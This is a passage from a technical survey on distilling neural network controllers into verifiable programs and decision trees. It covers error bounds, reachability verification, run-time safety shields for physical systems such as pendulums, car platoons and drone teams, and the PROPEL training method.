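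With continuous actions, the bound is uninformative, because two formulas for a force almost never give exactly the same number and ε is therefore close to 1. Replacing ε with the average distance between the two controllers' actions on the teacher's states can badly underestimate the error in operation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's trajectories by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances die out exponentially fast both with and without the expert's control. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial.

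Their theorem assumes that the learner sees only the expert's demonstrations and does not know the dynamics. Distillation usually has a simulator and a teacher that can label any state, and trees are not smooth, so the theorem does not predict that a distilled tree will fail. It does mean that a smooth program can fail even when its average error on the teacher's states is small.

### Treating the difference as a disturbance

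If δ is known, the network's action in any state of the region R equals the program's action plus some error e between −δ and δ. The network's closed loop is then one possible behaviour of

s′ = f(s, P(s) + e), with |e| ≤ δ.

A verifier can let e take any value in this range at every step. If it proves that the disturbed system stays safe and never leaves R, then the system controlled by the network also stays safe for every start state. The disturbed system must stay in R because δ limits the error only there. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses the continuous-time version of this argument, in which the reachable set of the disturbed system contains that of the system controlled by the network.

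For example, consider a system with one variable, s′ = 1.1s + a, whose safe states are those between −1 and 1. Without control, s drifts away from zero, but the program a = −0.6s gives s′ = 0.5s. If the network's action differs from the program's by e, where e is at most δ in size, then s′ = 0.5s + e, and the next state after any safe state is at most 0.5 + δ from zero. The safe set is therefore an inductive invariant if δ is at most 0.5. Any network that stays within 0.5 of the program throughout this set will keep a system that starts there safe for ever, whatever the network's size or architecture.

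Zhu and colleagues' verifier can handle bounded disturbances, which they use to model the changing curvature of a road. They restore the guarantee at run time instead of treating the difference between the program and the network as another bounded disturbance.

A related question is how far the network's trajectory can drift from the program's. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give a formula based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let the next state change by at most L_u times a change in the action, and by at most L times a change in the current state. An action error of δ then moves the next state by at most L_uδ. At each later step, the existing gap grows by a factor of at most L, and a new error of up to L_uδ joins it. After n steps, the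 gap is at most

L_uδ (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = L_uδ (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

If each step adds an error of at most 0.001, the bound grows as follows:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

The bound depends on which system L describes. Alsmeier and colleagues use the dynamics without feedback, because their controller plans a sequence of actions in advance. A comparison between a program and a network can instead use the closed loop under the program, which includes the program's corrections. In the one-variable example, L is 1.1 without feedback and 0.5 under the program. With δ = 0.1, the first value gives a bound of 116 after 50 steps, while the second gives 0.2 for any number of steps. A proof is therefore much easier to carry over to the network when the program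 strongly corrects deviations.

The formula doesn't work for a tree with a fixed action in each leaf. Two states on opposite sides of a threshold get different actions however close they are, so the closed loop has no Lipschitz constant. A verifier that computes reachable sets can still add the effect of e at every step.

Even this is of little use if the controller has only two possible pushes, because δ is then either zero or a full reversal of the force. One could instead identify the states where the tree and the network might disagree and have the verifier follow both pushes there. The proof can succeed only if these states form a narrow band and either push is acceptable within it.

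Alsmeier and colleagues apply the disturbance argument in the opposite direction. Their teacher is the controller with the proof, and the network is the student. The teacher uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action and plans again. They choose an error bound in advance, tighten the planner's limits so that errors of that size can't violate the real limits, and train a network to stay within the bound. The network then has the planner's safety and stability guarantees and runs faster. They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) also designs the training around a chosen error bound. Distillation for verification instead starts with a finished network, so one has to accept whatever δ the program achieves or retrain either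 the program or the network.

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) also has a network imitate a controller designed to be safe. It uses the network's largest error on a bounded region to limit how far apart the two controllers' trajectories can get, then enlarges the network's reachable set by that distance so that it also covers the original controller. The theorem's assumption that a largest error exists is mild, but a proof about a particular system needs the value of that error.

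### Certifying the largest difference

Testing the two controllers on sampled states can't establish δ alone, because the largest difference may lie between the samples. Lipschitz constants bound the difference there. If the two controllers have Lipschitz constants L_N and L_P, and every state in the region is within a distance r of a tested state, the difference anywhere in the region is at most the largest tested difference plus (L_N + L_P)r. Alsmeier and colleagues certify their networks this way, based on how densely the training data cover the state space.

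Huang and colleagues use the same idea inside a verifier for networks. At each control step, they enclose the current set of states in a box and replace the network on that box with a Bernstein polynomial, which they build from the network's outputs on a grid. They then divide the box into cells, compare the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell, and add an allowance for the rest of the cell. To keep the allowance below a chosen value, each side of the box needs

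L × (length of side) × √m ÷ allowance

cells, where m is the number of state variables. For a network with L = 10, a box with sides of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.01, this means about 20,000 cells with two variables and 1.6 billion with four.

The method works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including networks that mix different kinds of units, but it can be slow. For one ReLU controller with two state variables, it took 3,184 seconds to prove that the system reaches its goal after 35 control steps, while a more specialised method took 41 seconds.

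That method comes from Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. They fit a polynomial to samples of the network's output by regression and compute a guaranteed bound on the error in two stages:

1. Approximate the polynomial by linear formulas on a set of boxes, with a known maximum error.
2. Write the ReLU network and the linear formulas as one mixed-integer linear program, with an on-off variable for each unit and each box. A solver then bounds the largest difference between them.

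Adding the two errors gives the bound for the original polynomial. The second stage is relevant to distillation because an axis-aligned tree with linear leaves also divides its inputs into boxes and applies a linear formula in each. The same optimisation could therefore find δ for such a tree. The optimisation has to handle the whole network, but only for a single decision, without the dynamics.

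One of their examples is a mechanical system with four state variables, controlled by a network of 300 units. On a box of start states with sides of 0.1, the fitted polynomial is almost exactly linear:

0.62 + 1.01x₀ + 0.54x₁ − 0.69x₂ − 2.1x₃,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The network stays within 0.0178 of this polynomial throughout the box. For a smaller box of start states, Dutta and colleagues also tried using only the range of the network's possible outputs, which ignores how the action depends on the state. The overestimate became too large after two control steps, while the polynomials gave a tight result beyond 20.

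Huang and colleagues describe replacing a network with a simpler function in this way as a form of distillation. Unlike a distilled controller, however, the simpler function is a new polynomial that the verifier computes at every control step, valid only for the states reached by then. The proof applies to the network itself, but there is no single program that anyone could read or deploy. A program that stays within δ of the network over a whole region is harder to obtain, but it can have an inductive invariant and so support a proof for unlimited time.

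Newer tools mainly improve how they bound the network's output. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses the network verifier CROWN to compute guaranteed linear bounds on the controller's output at each control step, then tracks the system's motion with Taylor models until the next step.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point and can become useless across a wide set of states, especially where a controller blends sharply from one mode to another. Chebyshev polynomials keep the error small over the whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than necessary,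 while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as necessary. In closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar used the Chebyshev version to prove some properties that the Taylor version had left undecided. The change makes no difference if the dynamics and the controller are already polynomials.

### Verified trees for a team of drones

In work accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, Farooq and Iqbal use simulation rather than either of these bounds to connect their verified trees to the networks. Their drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. Each drone observes 14 numbers and can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells.

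Trees that read only the raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of decisions. The researchers therefore designed 50 features by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. Features about position raised agreement to 89.4%, features about messages to 94.7%, and features about the task to 97.9%. These figures are for teams of five with trees of depth 15. Networks that exchange continuous messages were harder to imitate, with agreement of at most 86.3%.

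The trees were then translated for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of an event in a system with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Every test in a tree has to become a comparison of whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". At each leaf, the model usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random one, with probabilities based on how often the leaf's action matched the network's on separate data.

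The state space of a whole team is too large for PRISM, so the collision check covers two drones at a time. The model represents the other drones as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. Adding the collision probabilities of all the pairs (a team of five has ten) gives an upper bound on the probability of any collision in the team. Verification took 52 minutes for a team of five and almost four hours for a team of seven.

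The five-drone model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It captured all the targets in 43.8% of episodes, short of the required 50%, and the drones divided up their roles in 68.8%, short of 75%. Farooq and Iqbal checked six of the 18 properties on the original networks, using 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Requirement | Trees (PRISM) | Networks (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
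| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the rate of capturing all the targets differs by 4.4 points. This may be because about 68% of the disagreements happen when at least three other drones are within communication range, and only 7% when another drone is within two cells. Farooq and Iqbal describe the safety differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but all three are larger than the margins of error they report, so the differences are probably real. Farooq and Iqbal did not simulate the other two safety properties,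 which concern deadlock and staying connected. They also give the networks a task success rate of 73.8% without explaining why it is so much higher than the 48.2% for capturing all the targets.

PRISM establishes the probability of each event in the model it receives. Adding up the probabilities for the pairs is also sound, provided that each one is correct. But every link between the model and the networks is an estimate: the trees' agreement with the networks, the random actions at the leaves and the behaviour of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal say that they do not claim a guaranteed upper bound.

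Their allowance for error is too large to support their conclusion that the collision probability stays well below the 1% limit. They allow 0.08 percentage points for each pair, which adds up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. Even for a team of five, this allowance would raise the verified 0.3% to 1.1%.

The simulations are therefore the main evidence that the networks are safe, and that evidence would be just as strong without the trees. The simulations cover only drones that start at uniformly random positions. Farooq and Iqbal point out that PRISM can check the same trees for other starting positions, such as tight clusters, without distilling again. But the 97.9% agreement was measured with the original starting positions, and clustered drones would spend more time in the crowded conditions where most disagreements occur.

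## Using a verified program as a run-time shield

A proof about a program carries over to a network only if someone can bound the difference between them. Zhu and colleagues avoid needing this bound by keeping the verified program in the control loop, where it can override the network. Their shield applies the network's action if the predicted next state lies inside the program's inductive invariant, and the program's action otherwise.

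The invariant contains every start state, so the system starts inside it. At each step, if the network's action passes the check, the next state is also inside. If the action fails, the program acts instead, and the proof about the program guarantees that its action keeps the system inside. The system therefore never leaves the invariant, which contains no unsafe state. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so any other controller could replace it.

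The shield may reject a safe action. An action that takes the system outside the invariant may be harmless, but there is no proof that the program can keep the system safe from there. Some interventions are therefore unnecessary, and a good shield keeps their number low.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Zhu and colleagues use Euler's method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate during each 0.01-second step, and replace functions such as sines with polynomials. They acknowledge that Euler's method can be inaccurate for highly non-linear systems but don't bound the error. The proof also covers only the states at the ends of the steps, not the motion between them.

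If the model includes a disturbance within known limits, the shield should accept an action only if every disturbance within those limits leads to a state inside the invariant. The published algorithm, however, predicts only one next state. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the limits by fitting a normal distribution to observations. Because a normal distribution is unbounded, limits estimated this way hold only with some probability.

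### Finding the program and its invariant

The user chooses the general form of the program, which in these experiments is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. A random search finds the weights θ, starting from zero. In each round, it picks a random direction δ, runs the program with the weights moved slightly forwards and slightly backwards along δ, and scores both versions. It moves θ towards the better one by an amount that depends on the difference in scores. The score combines how closely the program matches the network in the states the program visits with the large penalty for unsafe states.

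To prove the program safe, a solver looks for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can't reach a state where E is positive. The states with E ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. A function like E is called a barrier certificate. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a more general kind, defined over K steps, which reduces to the classical one when K is 1.

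The third condition is stricter than necessary, since E could safely rise and fall as long as it stayed at or below zero, but it makes the search for coefficients much easier. If two polynomials meet all three conditions, so does any weighted average of them, so the search is a convex problem that sum-of-squares optimisation can handle.

If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, and the failure doesn't identify a start state from which it goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat any start state without a proof as a counterexample. Their loop is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which failed proofs determine what the search tries next:

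1. Pick a start state that no invariant covers yet, and draw a box around it. At first, the box is large enough to include all the start states.
2. Fit a program to the network, using runs that start in the box.
3. Look for a barrier certificate for this program and these start states. If there is none, halve the size of the box and return to step 2.
4. If there is one, add the program and its invariant as a new branch. Stop if the invariants together cover every start state, which an SMT solver checks. Otherwise, return to step 1.

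The finished program applies the formula of the first branch whose invariant contains the current state. Each formula keeps the system inside its branch's invariant, so the system never leaves the union of the invariants.

The loop may never end. The box can keep shrinking around a start state from which no program of the chosen form is safe, or for which no polynomial of the chosen degree can prove a program safe. Even if every proof eventually succeeds, the new invariants can keep getting smaller, for example by each covering only half of the remaining start states, so that some always remain. In the experiments, the loop always finished and produced programs with at most four branches.

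### Two branches for the Duffing oscillator

The Duffing oscillator behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its position x changes at the rate y, and its velocity y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where a is the controller's action. The start states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y is outside the range −5 to 5.

The loop first picks the start state (−0.46, −0.36). It can't prove a program safe for all start states, but after shrinking the box it finds the formula a = 0.39x − 1.41y, with a barrier certificate E₁ of degree 4. The invariant of this branch doesn't contain the start state (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. From there, the loop finds a second formula, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with the certificate

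E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

The loop ends because the two invariants together cover all the start states. Neither would be enough alone, since the first contains only the two left-hand corners of the start box and the second only the two right-hand ones.

Suppose a network controls this system and the state is (2.5, 2), a corner of the start box where E₂ is about −7. If the network proposes a = 0, the predicted state after 0.01 seconds is (2.52, 1.81). E₂ is about −22 there, so the shield accepts the action. If the network proposes a = 20, the predicted state is (2.52, 2.01). E₂ is about 9 there and E₁ is also positive, so the shield instead applies the second formula, which gives a = −2.48 and lowers E₂ to about −26.

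### Results on 15 systems

Zhu and colleagues tested each shield in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. On the seven systems whose networks never failed on their own, which have two to four variables, the shield never intervened. The table covers the other eight, and its last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles into a steady state:

| System | Variables | Failed runs without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
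|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
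| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented every failure in simulation. The proof guarantees this if the simulator follows the same equations as the shield, so the result is not independent evidence that those equations describe the real system accurately. Finding each program and its invariants took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

On the pendulum, which must stay within 23 degrees of upright, the program needed three branches. It replaced only 65 of the network's five million decisions and prevented all 60 failures.

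The network is worth keeping because, with the shield, it was faster than the program alone on all 15 systems. On cart-pole, the program is safe by itself but takes almost three times as long to settle as the shielded network.

The 18-variable system consists of a two-variable oscillator and a filter that smooths its output, which has to stay below a limit. Under the network's control, the output often moved back and forth across this limit, so the shield replaced almost 2% of the network's decisions.

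A shield can also adapt a network to new conditions without retraining. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, which took at least 1,500 seconds each, and then changed the systems the networks controlled. After they lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 0.15 metres, the network failed in three runs. A new shield took 239 seconds to build and prevented all three failures with eight interventions. Making the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier caused 77 failures, and its new shield took 581 seconds to build and intervened 8,748 times. In both cases the researchers knew exactly what had changed and could update their model of the system. A shield built for the old pole would not be guaranteed to work with the new one.

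### Choosing the degree of the certificate

A polynomial of higher degree can follow the boundary of the safe region more closely, so the invariant can be larger and the shield can intervene less. But the solver has to find more coefficients, and the shield has to evaluate a longer formula at every step. Zhu and colleagues tried three degrees, with a limit of two hours for each proof:

| System | Degree | Time to verify | Interventions | Extra running time |
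|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | no proof | – | – |
| | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | no proof | – | – |
| | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| | 8 | no proof | – | – |

The intervention counts are far higher than in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they are comparable only with each other. On the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and almost quadrupled the extra running time.

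The number of variables limits the polynomial degree that the solver can handle. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms with two variables, as in the pendulum, and 4,845 with 16, as in the eight-car platoon. At degree 8, the maximums are 45 and 735,471, which explains why the solver handled degree 8 for the pendulum but not for the platoon. Zhu and colleagues used degree 4 for their main results.

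### Does imitating the network reduce interventions?

If the program chose the same actions as the network, the shield would never intervene, because the program's actions never lead out of the invariant. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect few interventions when the program stays close to the network, since the network's actions should then rarely lead out of the invariant.

The shield intervened about once per failed run on the quadcopter, the pendulum and the four-car platoon, which leaves little room for improvement. But it intervened 27 times per failed run on the eight-car platoon, 38 on cart-pole and 253 on the 18-variable oscillator. For the platoon, Zhu and colleagues blame the network. After each correction, it chose another unsafe action at the next step, so the shield kept correcting it until the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Every state in which the shield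 intervened was unsafe.

On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and about 24,000 did not. Zhu and colleagues attribute these 24,000 to the penalty for unsafe states, which pushes the program so far from a bad network that the two disagree even where the network is safe. Imitation therefore helps least when the network is bad, which is also when a shield is needed most.

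Zhu and colleagues didn't build a shield without imitation for comparison, so none of this shows that such a shield would intervene more. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes Aegis, a method that builds a shield without imitating the network, because an unsafe network is a bad example. Aegis starts with the formula from a linear quadratic regulator and adjusts the weights until the formula is provably safe from every start state, under a linear approximation of the system. The shield then replaces the network's action whenever it differs from the formula's by more than a threshold, which is 0.22 for one pendulum.

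Across eight systems, Aegis shields intervened an average of 313 times per 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for the shields of Zhu and colleagues. One version of cart-pole accounts for almost two thirds of the difference, and the numbers were nearly the same on one pendulum and the four-car platoon. Imitation is therefore not necessary for few interventions. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because the methods also use different rules for when to intervene.

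Under the Aegis rule, the safety proof also no longer covers the combined system. The formula is proven safe only from certain states, and the shield doesn't check whether the network has taken the system outside them. Shi and colleagues choose the threshold by Bayesian optimisation, using simulated runs to count failures and unnecessary interventions. No run failed with the chosen thresholds, but with random ones, 117 runs in 1,000 failed on average, compared with 79 without a shield. Checking that the next state is one of those from which the formula is proven safe would restore the argument for safety, at least for the linear model. Another option is to treat the permitted difference of 0.22 as a disturbance and prove that the formula tolerates it.

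Performance also improved little with fewer interventions. The networks took 13.3 steps on average to settle without a shield and 23.6 with one, while the linear formulas alone took 25.1.

Aegis can handle only convex safe regions, without holes or separate parts. Shi and colleagues attribute the same limit to Zhu and colleagues' earlier method, but this seems to be a misreading. In that method, convexity applies to the set of valid certificates rather than the safe region, and Zhu and colleagues also shielded a car that had to avoid an obstacle in its path.

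Imitation may also make a safe program easier to find. For a pendulum whose action had to stay between −1 and 1, Zhu and colleagues couldn't train a safe linear program directly despite many attempts, but quickly found one by imitating a network. They also observed that linear quadratic regulators often violate safety limits. The results for Aegis agree, since 43 runs in 1,000 failed when Shi and colleagues didn't adjust the weights. But with the adjustment, Aegis found safe formulas for all eight systems without a teacher.

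### Shields that allow every safe action

In a finite model, one can compute the largest set of states from which some controller can stay safe forever. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) explain in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a shield interferes as little as possible with any controller if it blocks an action only when that action could lead out of this set. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) adds that this shield is unique for a given safety requirement. No distilled shield can be more permissive, because its program's invariant is at most as large as this set. Distillation is useful when the largest set is too hard to compute, as it usually is for continuous systems with many variables.

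For continuous systems with few variables, one can approximate the largest set on a grid. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this and stores the result as a decision tree. The tool starts with all the cells that contain only safe states, then repeatedly removes every cell from which no action is certain to lead to the remaining cells, until nothing changes. In each remaining cell, the shield allows all the actions that keep the system within the remaining cells. The tool merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger boxes, which become the leaves of the tree. The tree allows the same actions as the grid.

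In the main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. The ball has two continuous variables, height and velocity, and merging reduces the grid from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes. If the grid uses the ball's energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells are enough, and merging leaves 79 boxes. The shield for an electrical circuit that raises a voltage shrank from 136,800 cells to 571 boxes.

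These trees are not formally verified, because the tool simulates only a few sample points in each cell to find out where an action leads, and so can miss a dangerous transition. Brorholt and colleagues instead tested the finished shield. None of 10,000 runs with the ball failed, which gives 99% confidence that at most 0.053% of runs fail.

A tree that allows every safe action can also be hard to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that such trees tend to be large, as they were for dtControl's tables, because each leaf has to hold a whole set of actions. For finite models, the paper uses a small tree to sort states by risk and, at run time, further small trees to explain which actions the shield allows in the current situation.

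### When the model is uncertain

All these shields need a model that stays accurate. If some of the model's constants are unknown, the designer has to assume worst-case values, and the shield may intervene far too often. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that becomes more permissive as it learns these constants from measurements.

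One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. The shield lets it accelerate only if it could do so until the next decision and still brake in time. If the train travels at speed v, accelerates at rate A, brakes at rate B and decides every T seconds, the distance left has to be at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 20 metres per second, with A, B and T all equal to 1, this is 241 metres. Suppose that the real acceleration is θ times the commanded one plus φ, where θ is known only to be between 0.8 and 1.2 and φ to be at most 0.1 in magnitude. In the worst case, the train accelerates at 1.3 and brakes at only 0.7, so it needs 345 metres. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.02 in magnitude, 259 metres are enough.

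The proof treats the bounds on θ and φ as unknowns and holds for all their permitted values, so the shield can update them without a new proof. It also covers the train's motion between decisions, which the proofs of Zhu and colleagues do not. Because the measurements are noisy, the bounds have a small probability of being wrong, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic. An expert has to write the shield and its invariant by hand, whereas Zhu and colleagues' loop finds both from a general template.

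The newer methods have not been applied to larger systems. The largest that Shi and colleagues tested was the four-car platoon, with seven inputs. A grid with only ten cells per variable would need 10¹⁸ cells for the 18 variables of the 2019 oscillator, which therefore remains the largest of these systems with a verified program as its shield. A more basic drawback, according to König and colleagues, is that any shield must stay in place as long as the controller is in use, which is why VESPA repairs the policy itself.

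## Alternating network training with projection onto verifiable programs

Distillation usually happens once, after the network is trained. Because that training doesn't account for the program's limits, the network may rely on behaviour that no short program can reproduce, and the program closest to it may be a poor controller. Verma, Le and colleagues call the lost return the distillation gap in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019). On a mountain car with continuous force, their networks averaged 97 points and the trees that VIPER extracted from them averaged 65.

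The alternative is to distil repeatedly during training. A network improves on the current program for a while, a new program imitates the result, and training continues from the new program. This keeps the network close to a policy that a program can express.

### Mirror descent over policies

This procedure is a form of mirror descent, a method for minimising a function over a restricted set. Each round takes a small step that lowers the function's value, ignoring the restriction, and then moves to the nearest permitted point.

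A made-up example shows why this can beat a single projection at the end. Suppose a controller multiplies two sensor readings by weights x and y, and a program may use only the first sensor, so its y must be 0. Let the cost be

10(x − y)² + (y − 2)².

The best unrestricted controller has x = y = 2 and a loss of 0. The program nearest to it keeps x = 2 but sets y to 0, which raises the loss to 44. The best program has x = 0 and a loss of 4.

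We now start from the bad program and alternate gradient steps with projection. With a step size of 0.01, the first gradient step gives x = 1.6 and y = 0.44, and the projection sets y back to 0. The cost is then 29.6. Each further round shrinks x by a fifth, and after ten rounds the cost is below 4.5.

With real policies, each point is a function from states to actions. Programs rarely have a usable gradient, so the step must be taken in a larger space that includes neural networks, where standard training methods work. Projection is then an imitation problem of finding the program closest to the improved policy. Mirror descent allows several measures of closeness, and Verma and colleagues mainly use the squared difference between actions.

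### PROPEL

Their algorithm, PROPEL, adds a network's output to a program's. The policy in the larger space is

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where π is the program, f the network and λ a small constant. If the program sets the accelerator to 0.30, the network outputs 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the car receives 0.35. PROPEL works as follows:

1. Start with a program, such as a simple handwritten controller, or distil one from a trained network.
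2. Update: hold the program fixed and train a new network f to lower the cost of the sum. The experiments use DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.
3. Project: use h as the teacher and fit a new program to it with DAgger. The search for the program can be the one from NDPS or the tree fitting from VIPER.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

NDPS and VIPER alone correspond to a single projection with no updates afterwards. Repeated projections would need many more simulator runs if each started from scratch, so PROPEL keeps the states from earlier rounds and relabels them with the current h.

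### The regret bound

Let J be a policy's expected cost. Verma and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the programs' average expected cost exceeds that of the best program by at most a constant times

σ√(1/T + ε) + β.

- σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, which are noisy because they come from a limited number of episodes.
- ε is the projection error, the largest distance between the program found in a round and the best possible imitation.
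- β is the bias of the gradient estimates. One source of it is that PROPEL computes gradients only for the network part of the policy.

The bias and the projection error persist across rounds but don't accumulate. With ε = 0.01, the square root is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1, so beyond some point a better program search helps more than further training.

The proof assumes that J is convex in the space of policies, so averaging two policies' actions never gives a higher cost than the average of their costs. Control tasks easily violate this assumption. A car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but averaging the two steering commands may send it straight into the obstacle. The set of programs also has to be convex, which Verma and colleagues achieve by allowing random mixtures of programs. The bound therefore supports the design, but evidence that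 it works has to come from experiments.

A second version of the bound, λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L², is supposed to show the effect of λ. Here L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. This version can't hold for very small λ because the simplification leaves out a term that grows as λ shrinks. At λ = 0 the network has no influence and the program never improves, yet the bound is zero, which would mean that the program is already optimal.

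### PROPEL on the race track

The main experiments use five tracks in TORCS, with 25 training runs per track. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. "Crashed" means that more than half the runs ended in a crash.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
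| DDPG network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL program, started from the network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
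| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |
| PROPEL tree, started from the network | 78 (16%) | 85 (4%) | crashed (56%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |

NDPS and VIPER crash exactly as often as the DDPG networks, presumably because a student can't recover from a teacher that never learned to finish the track. PROPEL normally starts from the handwritten controller, which is slow but never crashes, so a fair comparison with one-off distillation uses the versions of PROPEL that also start from the network. These versions are still faster and crash less often than one-off distillation on G-Track and E-Road. On Aalborg, the program version is faster but slightly less reliable, and the tree version fails in more than half the runs. Without the handwritten start, PROPEL does no better than one-off distillation on the two hardest tracks.

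PROPEL also closed most of the gap on two classic control tasks:

| Policy | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG network | 97.2 | −133 |
| NDPS program | 67.0 | −436 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −188 |
| VIPER tree | 64.9 | −394 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139 |

The one-off distillation results in this table look weak, though. Marton and colleagues' distilled trees scored 96 and 97 on the mountain car, and NDPS averaged −147 on the pendulum in Orfanos and Lelis's comparison. Distillation therefore doesn't have to lose much performance on these tasks, and better tuning might have left PROPEL little to gain.

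Verma and colleagues used Z3 to verify one property of one program, which took 0.49 seconds. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.003, the program's acceleration output changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. As with the earlier NDPS proofs, the property doesn't involve the car's movement. PROPEL's projection step also has no safety requirement, so the next program could be less safe than the last.

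### REVEL

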